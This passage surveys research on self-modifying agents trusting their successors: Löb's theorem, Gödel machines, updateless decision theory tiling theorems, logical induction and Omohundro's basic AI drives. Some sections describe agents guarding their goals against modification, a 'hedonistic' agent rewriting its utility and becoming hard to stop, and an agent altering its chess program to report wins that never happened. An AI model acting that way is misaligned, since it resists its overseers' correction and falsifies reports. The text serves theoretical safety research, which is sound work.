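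Benja Fallenstein devised the second, which lets every agent use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an agent may act only if it can prove the action is safe for the next κ steps. The theory also has a weakened form of the missing premise, namely that if κ is greater than zero and the theory proves some statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1.

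Suppose an agent checks one step directly and then hands over to a successor with the same theory and rule. The successor acts only if it has proved that κ steps are safe, and the weakened premise lets the first agent infer from such a proof that κ − 1 steps are actually safe. Adding the step already checked gives the κ safe steps that the first agent had to prove. The premise produces no contradiction, because each claim about κ depends on a claim about a smaller number and the premise has no effect when κ is zero.

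An outside mathematician can see that these agents are safe for any number of steps, since the argument works for every value of κ. The agents themselves cannot prove that κ is greater than zero, so they have no proof that their successors are safe for even ten steps.

Weaver thinks both series have "a nonstandard flavor" and that this is probably unavoidable without changing the problem. He offers a third series with the same flavor. Each agent must prove that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that its goal holds. The number of repetitions is unspecified, but each successor's number is one lower than its builder's. The criteria seem to get stricter with each generation, but they are in effect equivalent because the numbers have no definite values.

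A later approach weakens the agent's insight into its own mind. The agents in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) know only true things and have strong evidence for their beliefs, but they don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in the resulting logic for either knowledge or belief. Limited computing power is not enough by itself to avoid the theorem, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of it for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

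### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent that tries to avoid the obstacle by never claiming certainty first needs a way to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and this leads to another paradox. One example is the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%". If the agent gives it 30% or more, the sentence is false, and the agent should have given it a probability near zero. If the agent gives it less than 30%, the sentence is true, and the agent should have given it a probability near one.

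In 2013 Paul Christiano, working with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, found a way to make such assignments consistent. The agent knows its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be as small as anyone likes but never zero. It then gives the sentence a probability of almost exactly 30% and is unsure whether that probability is above or below 30%. Their theorem shows that a consistent assignment exists but doesn't give a way to compute it.

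Stuart Armstrong then asked whether Löb's theorem still holds when "T proves A" is replaced by "A has a probability of at least 90%", or some other threshold below 100%. The usual proof fails because one of its steps moves from "A is provable" to "it is provable that A is provable". With probabilities, that step weakens the bound slightly, and the rest of the proof requires the original bound.

A simple counterexample shows that a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem fails. Let F be a contradiction. The agent can prove that F has a probability below 10%, so it can prove that the claim "F has a probability of at least 90%" is false. A false claim implies anything, so the agent can also prove "if F has a probability of at least 90%, then F is true". The probabilistic theorem would then require the agent to prove F, which it can disprove.

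This removes the obstacle but does not provide a working agent. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not prove that probabilistic agents would approve successors like themselves. Their own work on expected utility maximizers attempts to prove this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had extended their model to probabilities only crudely, and left open what decision criterion a self-modifying probabilistic agent should use.

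### The Gödel machine

Ten years before the tiling paper, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program runs two processes side by side. One deals with the outside world, using any method the designer likes. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment, the costs and rewards of its actions, and its utility function.

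The machine searches for a new program together with a proof of a "target theorem", which states that switching to the new program now has higher utility than continuing to run the present one. It switches as soon as it finds such a pair. The new program may replace any part of the old software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal, in the sense that the machine has nothing to gain by waiting for a better rewrite. Continuing to run the present program includes continuing to search, so its utility already reflects every better rewrite the machine might find later. The machine switches only if it has proved that switching now is better than continuing. Schmidhuber uses the same reasoning to answer the worry that a later rewrite might do damage. The machine makes the first change only if it has proved the change useful with all later changes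 taken into account.

This sets a condition for the proof but leaves open whether the machine can ever meet it. If the new program will make decisions based on further proofs from the same axioms, the machine needs a reason to think those proofs will be right, which again requires the missing premise. Yudkowsky considers Schmidhuber's criterion for switching underspecified.

Some rewrites avoid the difficulty. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine can prove that the faster code does the same things sooner without proving that those things are good. Schmidhuber expects most rewrites of the proof searcher to be of this limited kind, and accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore changes it can't prove are improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent of the 2020s, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel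 machine but uses test scores instead of proofs.

### When the axioms or the goal are wrong

The optimality theorem holds relative to the designer's utility function and axioms, and it assumes the axioms are consistent. If they contradict each other, every statement has a proof, including the target theorem for a rewrite that erases the machine's memory.

Axioms can also be consistent but false. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that has an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m. and knows that the shops close at 8:30. It doesn't have time to plan the best route, but it can prove that it should set off at once. If its axioms wrongly gave the closing time as 9:30, it might validly prove that an hour of planning was worthwhile, and then arrive after the shops had closed.

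Whether experience would correct the mistake depends on how the designer wrote the axioms. The machine can turn what it observes into theorems. If an axiom states as certain that the shop is open at 9:15, and the machine observes that it is shut, the theory contradicts itself and the machine can prove anything. An error that had only wasted an evening can then justify any rewrite. Schmidhuber recommends probabilistic axioms, partly because an unexpected observation doesn't contradict a prediction that was less than certain.

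Those axioms must still assign probabilities to the possible environments before the machine has observed much. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that these starting probabilities are arbitrary, so a machine's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than another machine's statistical calculations. The objection is weaker for proofs about the machine's own code, which the machine can read in full.

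Weaver's system has a stranger example of a consistent falsehood. If we add to ordinary arithmetic the axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent, then by Gödel's theorem the result is consistent if arithmetic is, even though the new axiom is false. With Weaver's rules for assertibility, this theory proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every sentence is then assertible, and a machine that treats assertibility as permission may take any action. Weaver's guarantee against this requires the starting axioms to be true, which the machine cannot check from within its own theory.

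A mistaken utility function is harder for a Gödel machine to replace than a mistaken axiom. The machine may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber allows the designer to choose a utility function based on the worst case instead of the average. A machine with that function would reject a bolder successor, as the cautious agent did when it faced a single coin toss, and would have a proof that this was the right choice by its own utility function.

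Schmidhuber notes that if the machine can get the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It could then no longer reconsider its behavior, and if the reward did not represent what the designer wanted, no remaining part of the machine could detect the mismatch.

### Whether self-modification needs proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, Yudkowsky argues for proofs because the risks of repeated rewrites add up. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the agent's goals. The chance that at least one has done so is about 10% after 1,000 rewrites and about 63% after 10,000. He thinks good average results on test problems can't bring the risk per rewrite low enough if a single bad change could alter how the agent represents its goals.

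Proofs fail differently. If the axioms are true, every rewrite that has a valid proof is safe in the respect proved. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, that 1% risk applies once to the whole series of rewrites, however long it is. Yudkowsky thinks this is realistic for early rewrites because they take place inside a computer chip, where events are very nearly deterministic. But Schmidhuber points out that all physical hardware makes errors, so no theorem is certain on a realistic machine, and each rewrite again carries a small risk.

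Engineers can object that they already prove useful things about programs without solving any puzzle about self-trust. A programmer can propose only changes that are easy to check, for instance by sorting the program's possible states into a manageable number of groups and verifying every transition between them, and so doesn't need a method that works on every possible program. An agent could likewise reject any rewrite too complicated to verify. It would miss some good rewrites, but that loss may be small.

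Defenders of the research reply that this works only while the agent can analyze the actual program it is about to install. If the agent builds a successor that builds another, and so on for a million generations, it can't examine the last design, which may rest on principles nobody has discovered yet. It has to argue that every member of the series approves only safe successors, and that argument requires the missing premise. Engineers rely on the same premise without a second thought when they say "this program is safe because it accepts only changes with a proof of safety", but the program can't rely on it.

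People also predict their own behavior reasonably well without formal proofs, and Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from making plans. The defenders agree, but doubt that ordinary judgment is reliable enough for a billion unsupervised changes to one's own mind. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether some way of reasoning is much safer than human judgment but different enough from formal logic to avoid the obstacle. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that reviewed the institute's research, summarized the institute's position as a bet that obstacles to proof would also be obstacles for practical reasoners. The reply was that this summary wasn't quite accurate. In the abstract of their 2015 report for MIRI, Fallenstein and Soares say real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on proofs, but defend proofs as the best formal model then available.

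Another objection is that a designer can leave part of the agent fixed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested an agent whose methods of thinking and deciding never change, with the goal written into the part that decides. Only its store of beliefs would grow. Even if it became convinced that it should overwrite its mind with the digits of pi, it couldn't. But the commenter also saw that the goal makes sense only in light of certain beliefs, which can change. The commenter added that a fixed way of thinking may be unable to handle new kinds of belief, so the restriction that protects the agent from its own stupidity might also keep it from becoming very intelligent.

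Schmidhuber objects to fixed parts because they are slow. Marcus Hutter's earlier designs had a proof searcher that nothing could modify, and Schmidhuber estimates that these designs are typically slowed by a factor far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which they can never remove. A fixed core also controls only what happens inside the agent. An agent that can act on the world can write a separate program without such a core, and must then judge that program in the ordinary way.

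Other commenters doubted that the model was relevant. One compared it to studying self-improvement by treating the Chinese economy as a self-improving system, and thought there might be 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of a future AI. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can solve the realistic problem without being able to solve the simple one. He argued that a person who couldn't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would be confused about chess and would have no hope of building Deep Blue. This shows why a toy model might be worth solving, but the commenter doubted that this was the right one. Modern systems learn from data and don't prove theorems before they act, which makes the doubt harder to dismiss now than it was in 2013.

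### Changes that carry their own proofs

Proofs have since become much easier to produce, because language models can write them and small programs can check them. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes applying this method to programs that modify themselves. Her design has a system to be modified, a proposer and a gate. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model, and nobody has to trust it. It submits each change with a proof, and the gate, which should be small and mechanical, admits the change only if the proof is valid.

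Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules can be changed while it runs. Each change must come with a proof, checked by the proof checker Lean, that it is a "conservative extension", which means roughly that whatever worked before still gives the same result. One proposal would treat a number placed in front of other numbers as an instruction to multiply, which previously had no meaning. The expression (2 3 4) then evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) is still 3, so the gate admits the change. Another proposal would double every numerical result. It has no valid proof, so the gate rejects it before it takes effect.

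The gate avoids the Löbian obstacle by checking one change at a time against a modest requirement, with the people who install it assuming that Lean is reliable. The interpreter can also change the gate's requirements, but only if the change passes another gate one level up, which has its own requirements. Amin lists the theory of such repeated self-reference among the open questions, along with which systems and gates can never work together.

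The gate preserves the original interpreter's existing results, including any wrong ones. If the original interpreter had evaluated (+ 1 2) as 4, the gate would reject a repair for the same reason that it rejects the doubling, because the repair would change an existing result. To fix the mistake, somebody would first have to loosen the requirement, and the gate above would have to approve that change.

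## An agent that asks whether to trust its own later choices

A gate like Amin's needs a proof for every change, but most decisions come without one. An agent that maximizes expected utility can ask the easier question of whether it expects to do better by interfering with its own later choices or by leaving them alone. The Löbian obstacle does not stop agents that reason in probabilities, and in *Understanding Trust* Demski and colleagues try to show that such agents would leave their later choices alone.

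Their definition of trust concerns decision points, the moments when an agent makes a choice. An agent at one decision point trusts another if it has the chance to modify the choice made there and does not prefer to do so. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. Someone may trust tomorrow's self to choose breakfast but not to get up, and so put the alarm clock across the room. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* uses people who keep snoozing their alarms to illustrate dynamic inconsistency, or having conflicting desires at different times. The two decision points can also belong to different agents, such as a person and a machine that wants to act on the person's behalf.

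### Paying after the coin has landed

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 in response to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. A UDT agent asks which response to its situation it would have wanted to commit to before it knew it would be in that situation. If it always acts on the answer, it should not need to make commitments in advance.

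The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in the same year. Omega, who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether you would have paid after heads, and gives you $100 if you would have and nothing otherwise.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
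|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega is asking for the money. CDT and EDT both advise refusing, because the $100 is now out of reach and paying would only lose money. Before the toss, an agent that followed either theory would have wanted to turn itself into one that pays, so it would not have trusted its later self. A UDT agent pays because it evaluates its response with its prior, the probabilities it had before it saw the coin, and under that prior paying is worth $45 more than refusing.

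Demski and colleagues compare this to a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of all the agent's possible selves. The obvious objection is that the self who pays exists, but the one who would have won $100 doesn't. Some philosophers would keep both verdicts, saying that paying is part of the best policy but refusing is the best act.

Demski's essay *Coherent Care* (2026) rejects this truce. It argues first that a decision problem should specify what would happen to any decision procedure put into it, including what Omega would predict about that procedure. Procedures that pay get an average of $45 over both results of the toss, and procedures that refuse get nothing. The essay also argues that an agent's decisions normally serve a common purpose, so good advice should not set them against each other. Schwarz's distinction between designing an agent and having to act would answer the first argument.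 The second conflicts with his view that an agent should treat its later acts like those of another person.

### Two presses of a button

Dai's first version of the theory, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. For each observation, the agent uses its prior to calculate the expected utility of responding with each possible action, and picks the action that scores highest. This calculation doesn't specify what the agent does in other situations, so the agent can get stuck with a poor combination of actions.

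Imagine that you offer a UDT 1.0 agent a red button and a green one. After it has pressed one, you erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second try, and let it choose again. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout. If the agent gives a probability of r to the other press being red, and its choice now tells it nothing about the other, then

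Red: r·$5

Green: (1 − r)·$10

Red looks better whenever r is above 2/3. An agent that starts out pessimistic about itself will press red both times and end with $5, and each press is a sensible response to the other.

If you didn't tell the agent which try it was on, it would avoid the trap. Both presses would then be responses to the same observation, so one choice would determine both, and the agent would choose green because it earns $10 rather than $5. Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, gets the same result in every case by comparing policies, which specify an action for each possible observation. Pressing green on both tries is worth $10, more than any other policy.

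An agent caught in the red trap has a reason to rewrite itself. It could hard-code itself to press green on the other try and then press green now, or it could switch to UDT 1.1. So UDT 1.0 cannot trust itself in every situation, and a theorem about its self-trust has to exclude such traps.

### When no rewrite looks better

People who worked on UDT had long supposed that agents following it would see no reason to change their decision rule, but in August 2024 *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* noted that nobody seemed to have a tiling theorem for UDT. *Understanding Trust* sketches three such theorems in its main text.

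In the model, a self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to certain observations in advance. Each such action has a harmless imitation that looks identical from outside. For instance, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also make the same motions without changing anything. So for any policy that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behavior that modifies nothing. The new policy replaces each self-modification with its imitation and directly specifies the responses that the modification would have forced.

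Demski and colleagues then assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on outward behavior. This is much the same sense in which Yudkowsky and Soares call problems "fair". Under this assumption, every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that doesn't modify the agent. UDT 1.1 picks the best policy overall, so it never strictly prefers one that self-modifies.

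Some such assumption is unavoidable, because an environment could penalize agents for staying as they are. But the assumption also excludes ordinary cases. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to a program that pays for its own computing time and may get a smaller bill after a rewrite that leaves its outward behavior unchanged. The theorem also allows an agent that is indifferent between keeping its rule and losing it to do either, so UDT 1.1 is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

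Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the result for a different reason. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses all its responses in advance, in one enormous calculation, so it has no later choices to trust. Under Vinge's principle, a capable agent cannot choose everything in advance, because it has to leave some of its reasoning until the situation arises.

UDT 1.0 leaves that work for later, and the second theorem covers it by adding an assumption about coordination. The assumption is that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions, judged by itself, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. The red trap violates this, since pressing green twice is the better policy but a single green press looks worse. Under this assumption, the proof is short. The agent's policy and its non-modifying counterpart are equally good overall, so at every observation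 the counterpart's action looks at least as good as the agent's own, and that action is never a self-modification.

This reasoning is nearly circular. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent trusts its decisions only because it already believes they are good.

### Trusting Tuesday's answer

In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. For example, a trading program may receive an offer for its shares on Tuesday. On Monday it could hard-code the answer "sell" or leave the decision until Tuesday. According to the theorem, hard-coding never looks strictly better to a UDT 1.0 agent if five assumptions hold.

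| Assumption | What it means for the program |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Hard-coding fixes the response to one other situation, and the fixed response is not itself a rewrite. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Hard-coding "sell" is worth exactly as much as pretending to hard-code it and then selling anyway. |
| Faith in joint argmax | The program expects at least as much from "whichever Tuesday answer belongs to the best pair of actions" as from that answer by name. |
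| Action coordination | The program is certain that the best Tuesday answer, considered alone, is also the one in the best pair. |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The program is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 on Tuesday, but need not know what it will answer. |

The "argmax" of a quantity is the option that makes it highest, and a "pair" here is one action for Monday and one for Tuesday.

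The proof compares hard-coding with the best ordinary action. By fairness, hard-coding "sell" is worth the same as pretending to hard-code it and then selling, which can't be worth more than the best pair of actions that avoids a rewrite on Monday. By the faith assumption, the program expects to do at least as well if it takes its best ordinary action on Monday and Tuesday's answer is the one from the best pair. By coordination, UDT 1.0 would select that same answer on Tuesday, and the program is already certain that it will follow UDT 1.0. So taking its best ordinary action on Monday, with no rewrite, looks at least as good as hard-coding.

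Unlike the other two theorems, this one satisfies Vinge's principle, at least formally, because the program has a description of how it will reach its answer on Tuesday but not the answer itself.

The argument depends mostly on the faith assumption. Suppose that on Monday the program values selling at 100 and holding at 90, but assigns equal probability to Tuesday's calculation picking either one. It then values leaving the choice to that calculation at 95, so it expects to gain 5 by hard-coding "sell". The faith assumption rules out this kind of doubt. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates Vinge's principle after all.

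The assumption also rules out only underrating the later choice, not overrating it. A program that valued Tuesday's answer at 120 for no good reason would meet this condition, and would be even less inclined to interfere than a program that valued it accurately.

Limited self-modification is also a severe condition. A rewrite that sets one response cannot represent a faster search or a better way of weighing evidence, which an agent would want because it doesn't know what answers will result. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this condition considerably, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences.

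A further difficulty is that the proof requires the program to hold expectations about its own expectations. In 2013, Christiano and others devised a scheme that makes such beliefs consistent, but no real machine could compute them.

### A wrong prior approves of itself

Every expected value in these theorems comes from the agent's own prior, and none of the proofs requires the prior to be accurate. Suppose the agent is certain that Omega's coin is fair, but the coin actually lands tails only 1% of the time. The policy of paying then loses $8.90 on average, but the agent pays because the policy is worth $45 under its prior. If somebody offers to turn it into an agent that refuses, it declines because it expects refusing to earn nothing. The theorem for UDT 1.1 still applies to this agent, even though its odds are wrong.

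Verity kept her poor estimate of Paolini's chances in much the same way, but she would have revised it given new evidence about the match. A UDT agent keeps evaluating its policies by the prior, no matter what it has seen, but a variant of counterfactual mugging shows that it can still learn.

Omega now uses a biased coin and has picked the bias at random, with every bias equally likely. Before the official toss, Omega flips the coin several times in front of the agent. If the official toss lands heads, should the agent take the earlier flips into account when deciding whether to pay?

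In one version of the problem, Omega considers after tails only what the agent would have done having seen these same flips. If h is the probability of heads given the flips, the policy of paying is worth

(1 − h)·$100 − h·$10

This is positive as long as h is below 10/11. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the probability of another heads after nine heads in nine flips is exactly 10/11, and the agent is indifferent. After ten heads in ten flips, the probability is 11/12. Paying would then lose about 83 cents on average, so a UDT 1.1 agent refuses. The agent chose this policy using its prior, but following the policy still involves learning from the flips.

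In the other version, Omega considers everything the agent might have seen. After tails, it pays the $100 with a probability equal to the probability that the agent would have paid, summed over all possible runs of flips, so refusing after ten heads lowers the agent's winnings even in worlds where the coin behaved quite differently. For each percentage point the agent's prior assigns to a run of ten heads, paying after that run costs the agent about 9 cents on average and brings in 50. The agent should pay whatever it has seen, as it did when the coin was fair.

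Learning counts, then, when Omega's prediction takes account of the same evidence. Demski and colleagues generalize this by splitting an expected value into branches, one for each thing the agent might observe:

E(u | act) = P(o₁ | act)·E(u | act, o₁) + P(o₂ | act)·E(u | act, o₂) + …

Here u is utility, "act" is how the agent would respond in the first branch, and o₁ and o₂ are possible observations. If that response barely affects the value of the other branches or the probability of any branch, only the first term matters, and the agent chooses as if it had updated on o₁. In counterfactual mugging, the response to heads changes what the agent wins after tails, so the other branches also matter.

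This gives a UDT agent a way to overcome a poor prior, provided the prior assigns the truth some probability. An agent that is certain a coin is fair would attribute even a thousand heads in a row to luck.

### Beliefs before the thinking is done

A designer would be unlikely to make an agent certain about a coin by mistake, but a prior about mathematics is much harder to get right. The agents in the theorems know all the consequences of their beliefs, while a real agent starts with opinions about calculations it hasn't yet done.

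The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that if your probabilities break them, a bookie can offer you a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that you would accept and on which you are sure to lose. The argument assumes that the bookie knows no more than you do. If you haven't computed the trillionth digit of pi, you might sensibly give a 10% probability that it is a 7. A bookie with a faster computer can win money from you by computing the digit, but that doesn't show that your 10% was foolish. With calculations, there is no clear line between what you know and what you don't, because inferences differ only in how much work they take.

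Scott Garrabrant and colleagues responded in 2016 with logical induction, which treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market for bets on statements. It requires, roughly, that no betting strategy that is simple to describe and quick to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This replaces the demand that nobody can ever make a Dutch book against the agent. A logical inductor is a procedure whose prices, revised each day, meet the new requirement. It can also hold sensible beliefs about its own future beliefs, which the third theorem requires.

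The guarantee is about the long run, but UDT relies on the prior. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, because it has done very little computation. Suppose they give a 99% probability that the trillionth digit of pi is odd. Omega offers a mugging based on that digit instead of a coin. It will ask for money if the digit is even, and if the digit is odd it will give $100 to anyone who would have paid. The early prices make paying a good policy for any amount up to $9,900. The agent later computes the digit, finds that it is even, and hands over thousands of dollars because of an opinion it formed before doing the arithmetic.

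Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to treat its calculations as the UDT agent treats the demonstration flips, using them whenever nothing in the other branches depends on its ignoring them. They don't yet know how to arrange this. One obstacle is that an agent that is only thinking doesn't obviously observe anything. They suggest treating its complete list of current beliefs as its observation. But a statement listing all those probabilities is far longer than any statement the agent currently has a probability for, so the agent would have no probabilities for what it might later observe.

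In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra consistency rules for these very long statements, under which every change in the inductor's prices amounts to ordinary learning from evidence. The rules still allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, and so to assign probability zero to every change that actually happens. Other proposed rules require that expectations add up properly, and that an agent that believes something of every number believe it of each particular number to the same degree. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some combination of these rules would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent with limited computing power and yield a more realistic tiling theorem. In 2023, Martín Soto and Demski had developed a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and they did not get a theorem.

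*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* lists conditions under which an expected utility maximizer would tile, some of which a logical inductor meets in the limit, but warns that the proof may have serious problems. Demski's research plan, *Seeking Collaborators*, discusses reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. This makes self-trust easy to model, but we learn little from this about real agents, which have to trust their later choices without foreseeing all of them.

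### Later work on self-trust

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), changes how the model treats self-modification. In the earlier theorems, rewrites are a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain. In the newer paper, according to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement, but it brings the model closer to machines that can damage themselves by accident.

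In *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who publishes research notes under that name, relaxes the faith assumption by letting the agent underrate its later choice by a small amount, ε. The shortfall does not grow in the proof, so no rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. For the trading program that valued Tuesday's answer at 95 instead of 100, ε is 5.

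The notes also argue that the average shortfall shrinks to zero if the agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results. In one version of the argument, the agent has to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. It does not have to carry out any irreversible rewrites, because under the fairness assumption it can learn what a rewrite is worth by imitating the rewrite and then taking the action it would have forced. The argument depends on repetition, so it does not help an agent that has a single momentous decision to make.

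UDT still needs a prior, which *Coherent Care* calls "a real cost" because CDT and EDT require only an agent's present beliefs (plus some causal information for CDT), while UDT also requires the beliefs the agent started with. Demski asks, for instance, which mathematical truths a prior should already contain. The essay was partly preparation for another tiling theorem, which Demski was still planning in February 2026. Demski's mentoring page at MATS, a research training program, describes a related project on agents that do update. The project would model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and an AI's progress as another, and study when the first should trust the second.

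In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski proposes giving the prior less power. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and chooses a policy as if the hypotheses were negotiating. If they can't agree, the agent falls back on updating in the ordinary way. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback.

Whether the agent pays in counterfactual mugging depends on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails belong to a single hypothesis, the policy of paying gains $45 under that hypothesis, and the agent pays. If they are separate hypotheses, paying loses $10 under the heads hypothesis and gains nothing in return, so the agent refuses. *Coherent Care* allows for an agent of the second kind, which wants its utility in the real world and treats how the coin lands as part of the question of what it should care about. Demski says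 this picture is not completely worked out.

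## A utility maximizer that may rewrite its policy at every step

Five years before the tiling paper, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems would guard their utility functions against modification. An agent's future actions will serve whatever goals it has by then. If it changes its goals today, it should expect to do less for its current goals, which are the ones it uses to judge the change.

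Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes an agent that loves books. A mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, could give it the goal of burning them, and it would then work against what it used to want. Rewriting its own software is an unusually sensitive action for such an agent because both the benefit of a faster algorithm and the harm from a slight change of goal last forever. Omohundro therefore expects these agents to study themselves closely and write their goals down explicitly before changing anything. Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

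In exceptional cases, a utility maximizer will change its utility function. It will store a different one if its current function rewards it for doing so. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might add a taste for revenge and show it to its enemies, since a believable threat can deter an attack. The 2013 paper adds bargains made under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to start caring about a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would give up some of its goals rather than be destroyed. In the cases of revenge and bargaining, the agent changes its goals because the change serves its present goals, much as a causal decision theorist turns itself into a one-boxer before the scan.

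### Actions that choose the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a set of theorems. At each step, their agent acts in the world, makes an observation and receives a utility between 0 and 1. Its policy determines each action from the whole history of actions and observations.

In the usual model of a utility maximizer, the policy never changes. Here, each action consists of a move in the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that names its current policy does not modify itself. The names could be the source code of programs. Some policies will have no name, because there are always more policies than names.

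Policy rewrites include a Gödel machine rewriting its code and a Mars rover damaging its computer by driving into a rock. They don't include ordinary learning, because a single policy can already specify how to respond to experience. In a variant of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, which its successor then pursues.

The agent cares less about later steps. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a future is

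u₁ + γ·u₂ + γ²·u₃ + …

where u₁ is the utility of the next step, u₂ that of the step after, and so on. If every step brings the maximum utility of 1, the total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

Like the theorems about updateless decision theory, the model assumes a kind of fairness, under which a modification matters only through the actions it leads to.

### Three ways of valuing the future

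An agent that can change itself faces two questions that a fixed agent doesn't. It must decide whether to judge the future by its present utility function or by the one it will have then. It must also predict whether its future actions will come from its present policy or from the one it is about to install. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how each answers these questions.

They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets its utility from legal moves and wins. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play earns an average of 0.6 per step. After the command, every result would give the agent a utility of 1, so it would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step by the original measure.

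| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future moves from | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function with one that is always satisfied, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no other utility function can be better for such an agent. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and people may find it hard to stop. It might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down.

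The ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it types the command, because it predicts that it will play equally well either way. It may type the command by accident, or damage its own circuits, without expecting to lose anything. A designer can easily build such an agent by treating it as outside the world it acts on.

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. If its initial policy is the best one by its own estimate, every later policy will also act as well as possible by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse than its present policy after some observation. The agent assigns that observation a nonzero probability, and after every other observation the successor can at best match the present policy. The successor is therefore worth strictly less on average, so the agent doesn't choose it. The same argument applies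 at every later step.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic formula adds up the original utility the agent will actually get. But the theorem about successors is stronger than an earlier result by Bill Hibbard, which showed only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The theorem shows that every optimal policy is safe, even if the agent breaks ties at random. A successor can still contain bad instructions for situations it will never reach.

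The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its own inputs. A realistic chess agent will not replace its utility function, but it may alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that a rational agent doesn't have to protect its goals. In their view, instrumental rationality requires an agent to use suitable means to the goals it has. Dropping a goal never breaks this requirement, they argue, because by the time the agent fails to pursue the goal, it no longer has that goal.

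In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and does something else on the second. The critic agreed that she does nothing irrational on the second day, but objected that when she decided not to press the button, she still wanted a blue wall and needed to keep the goal to get one.

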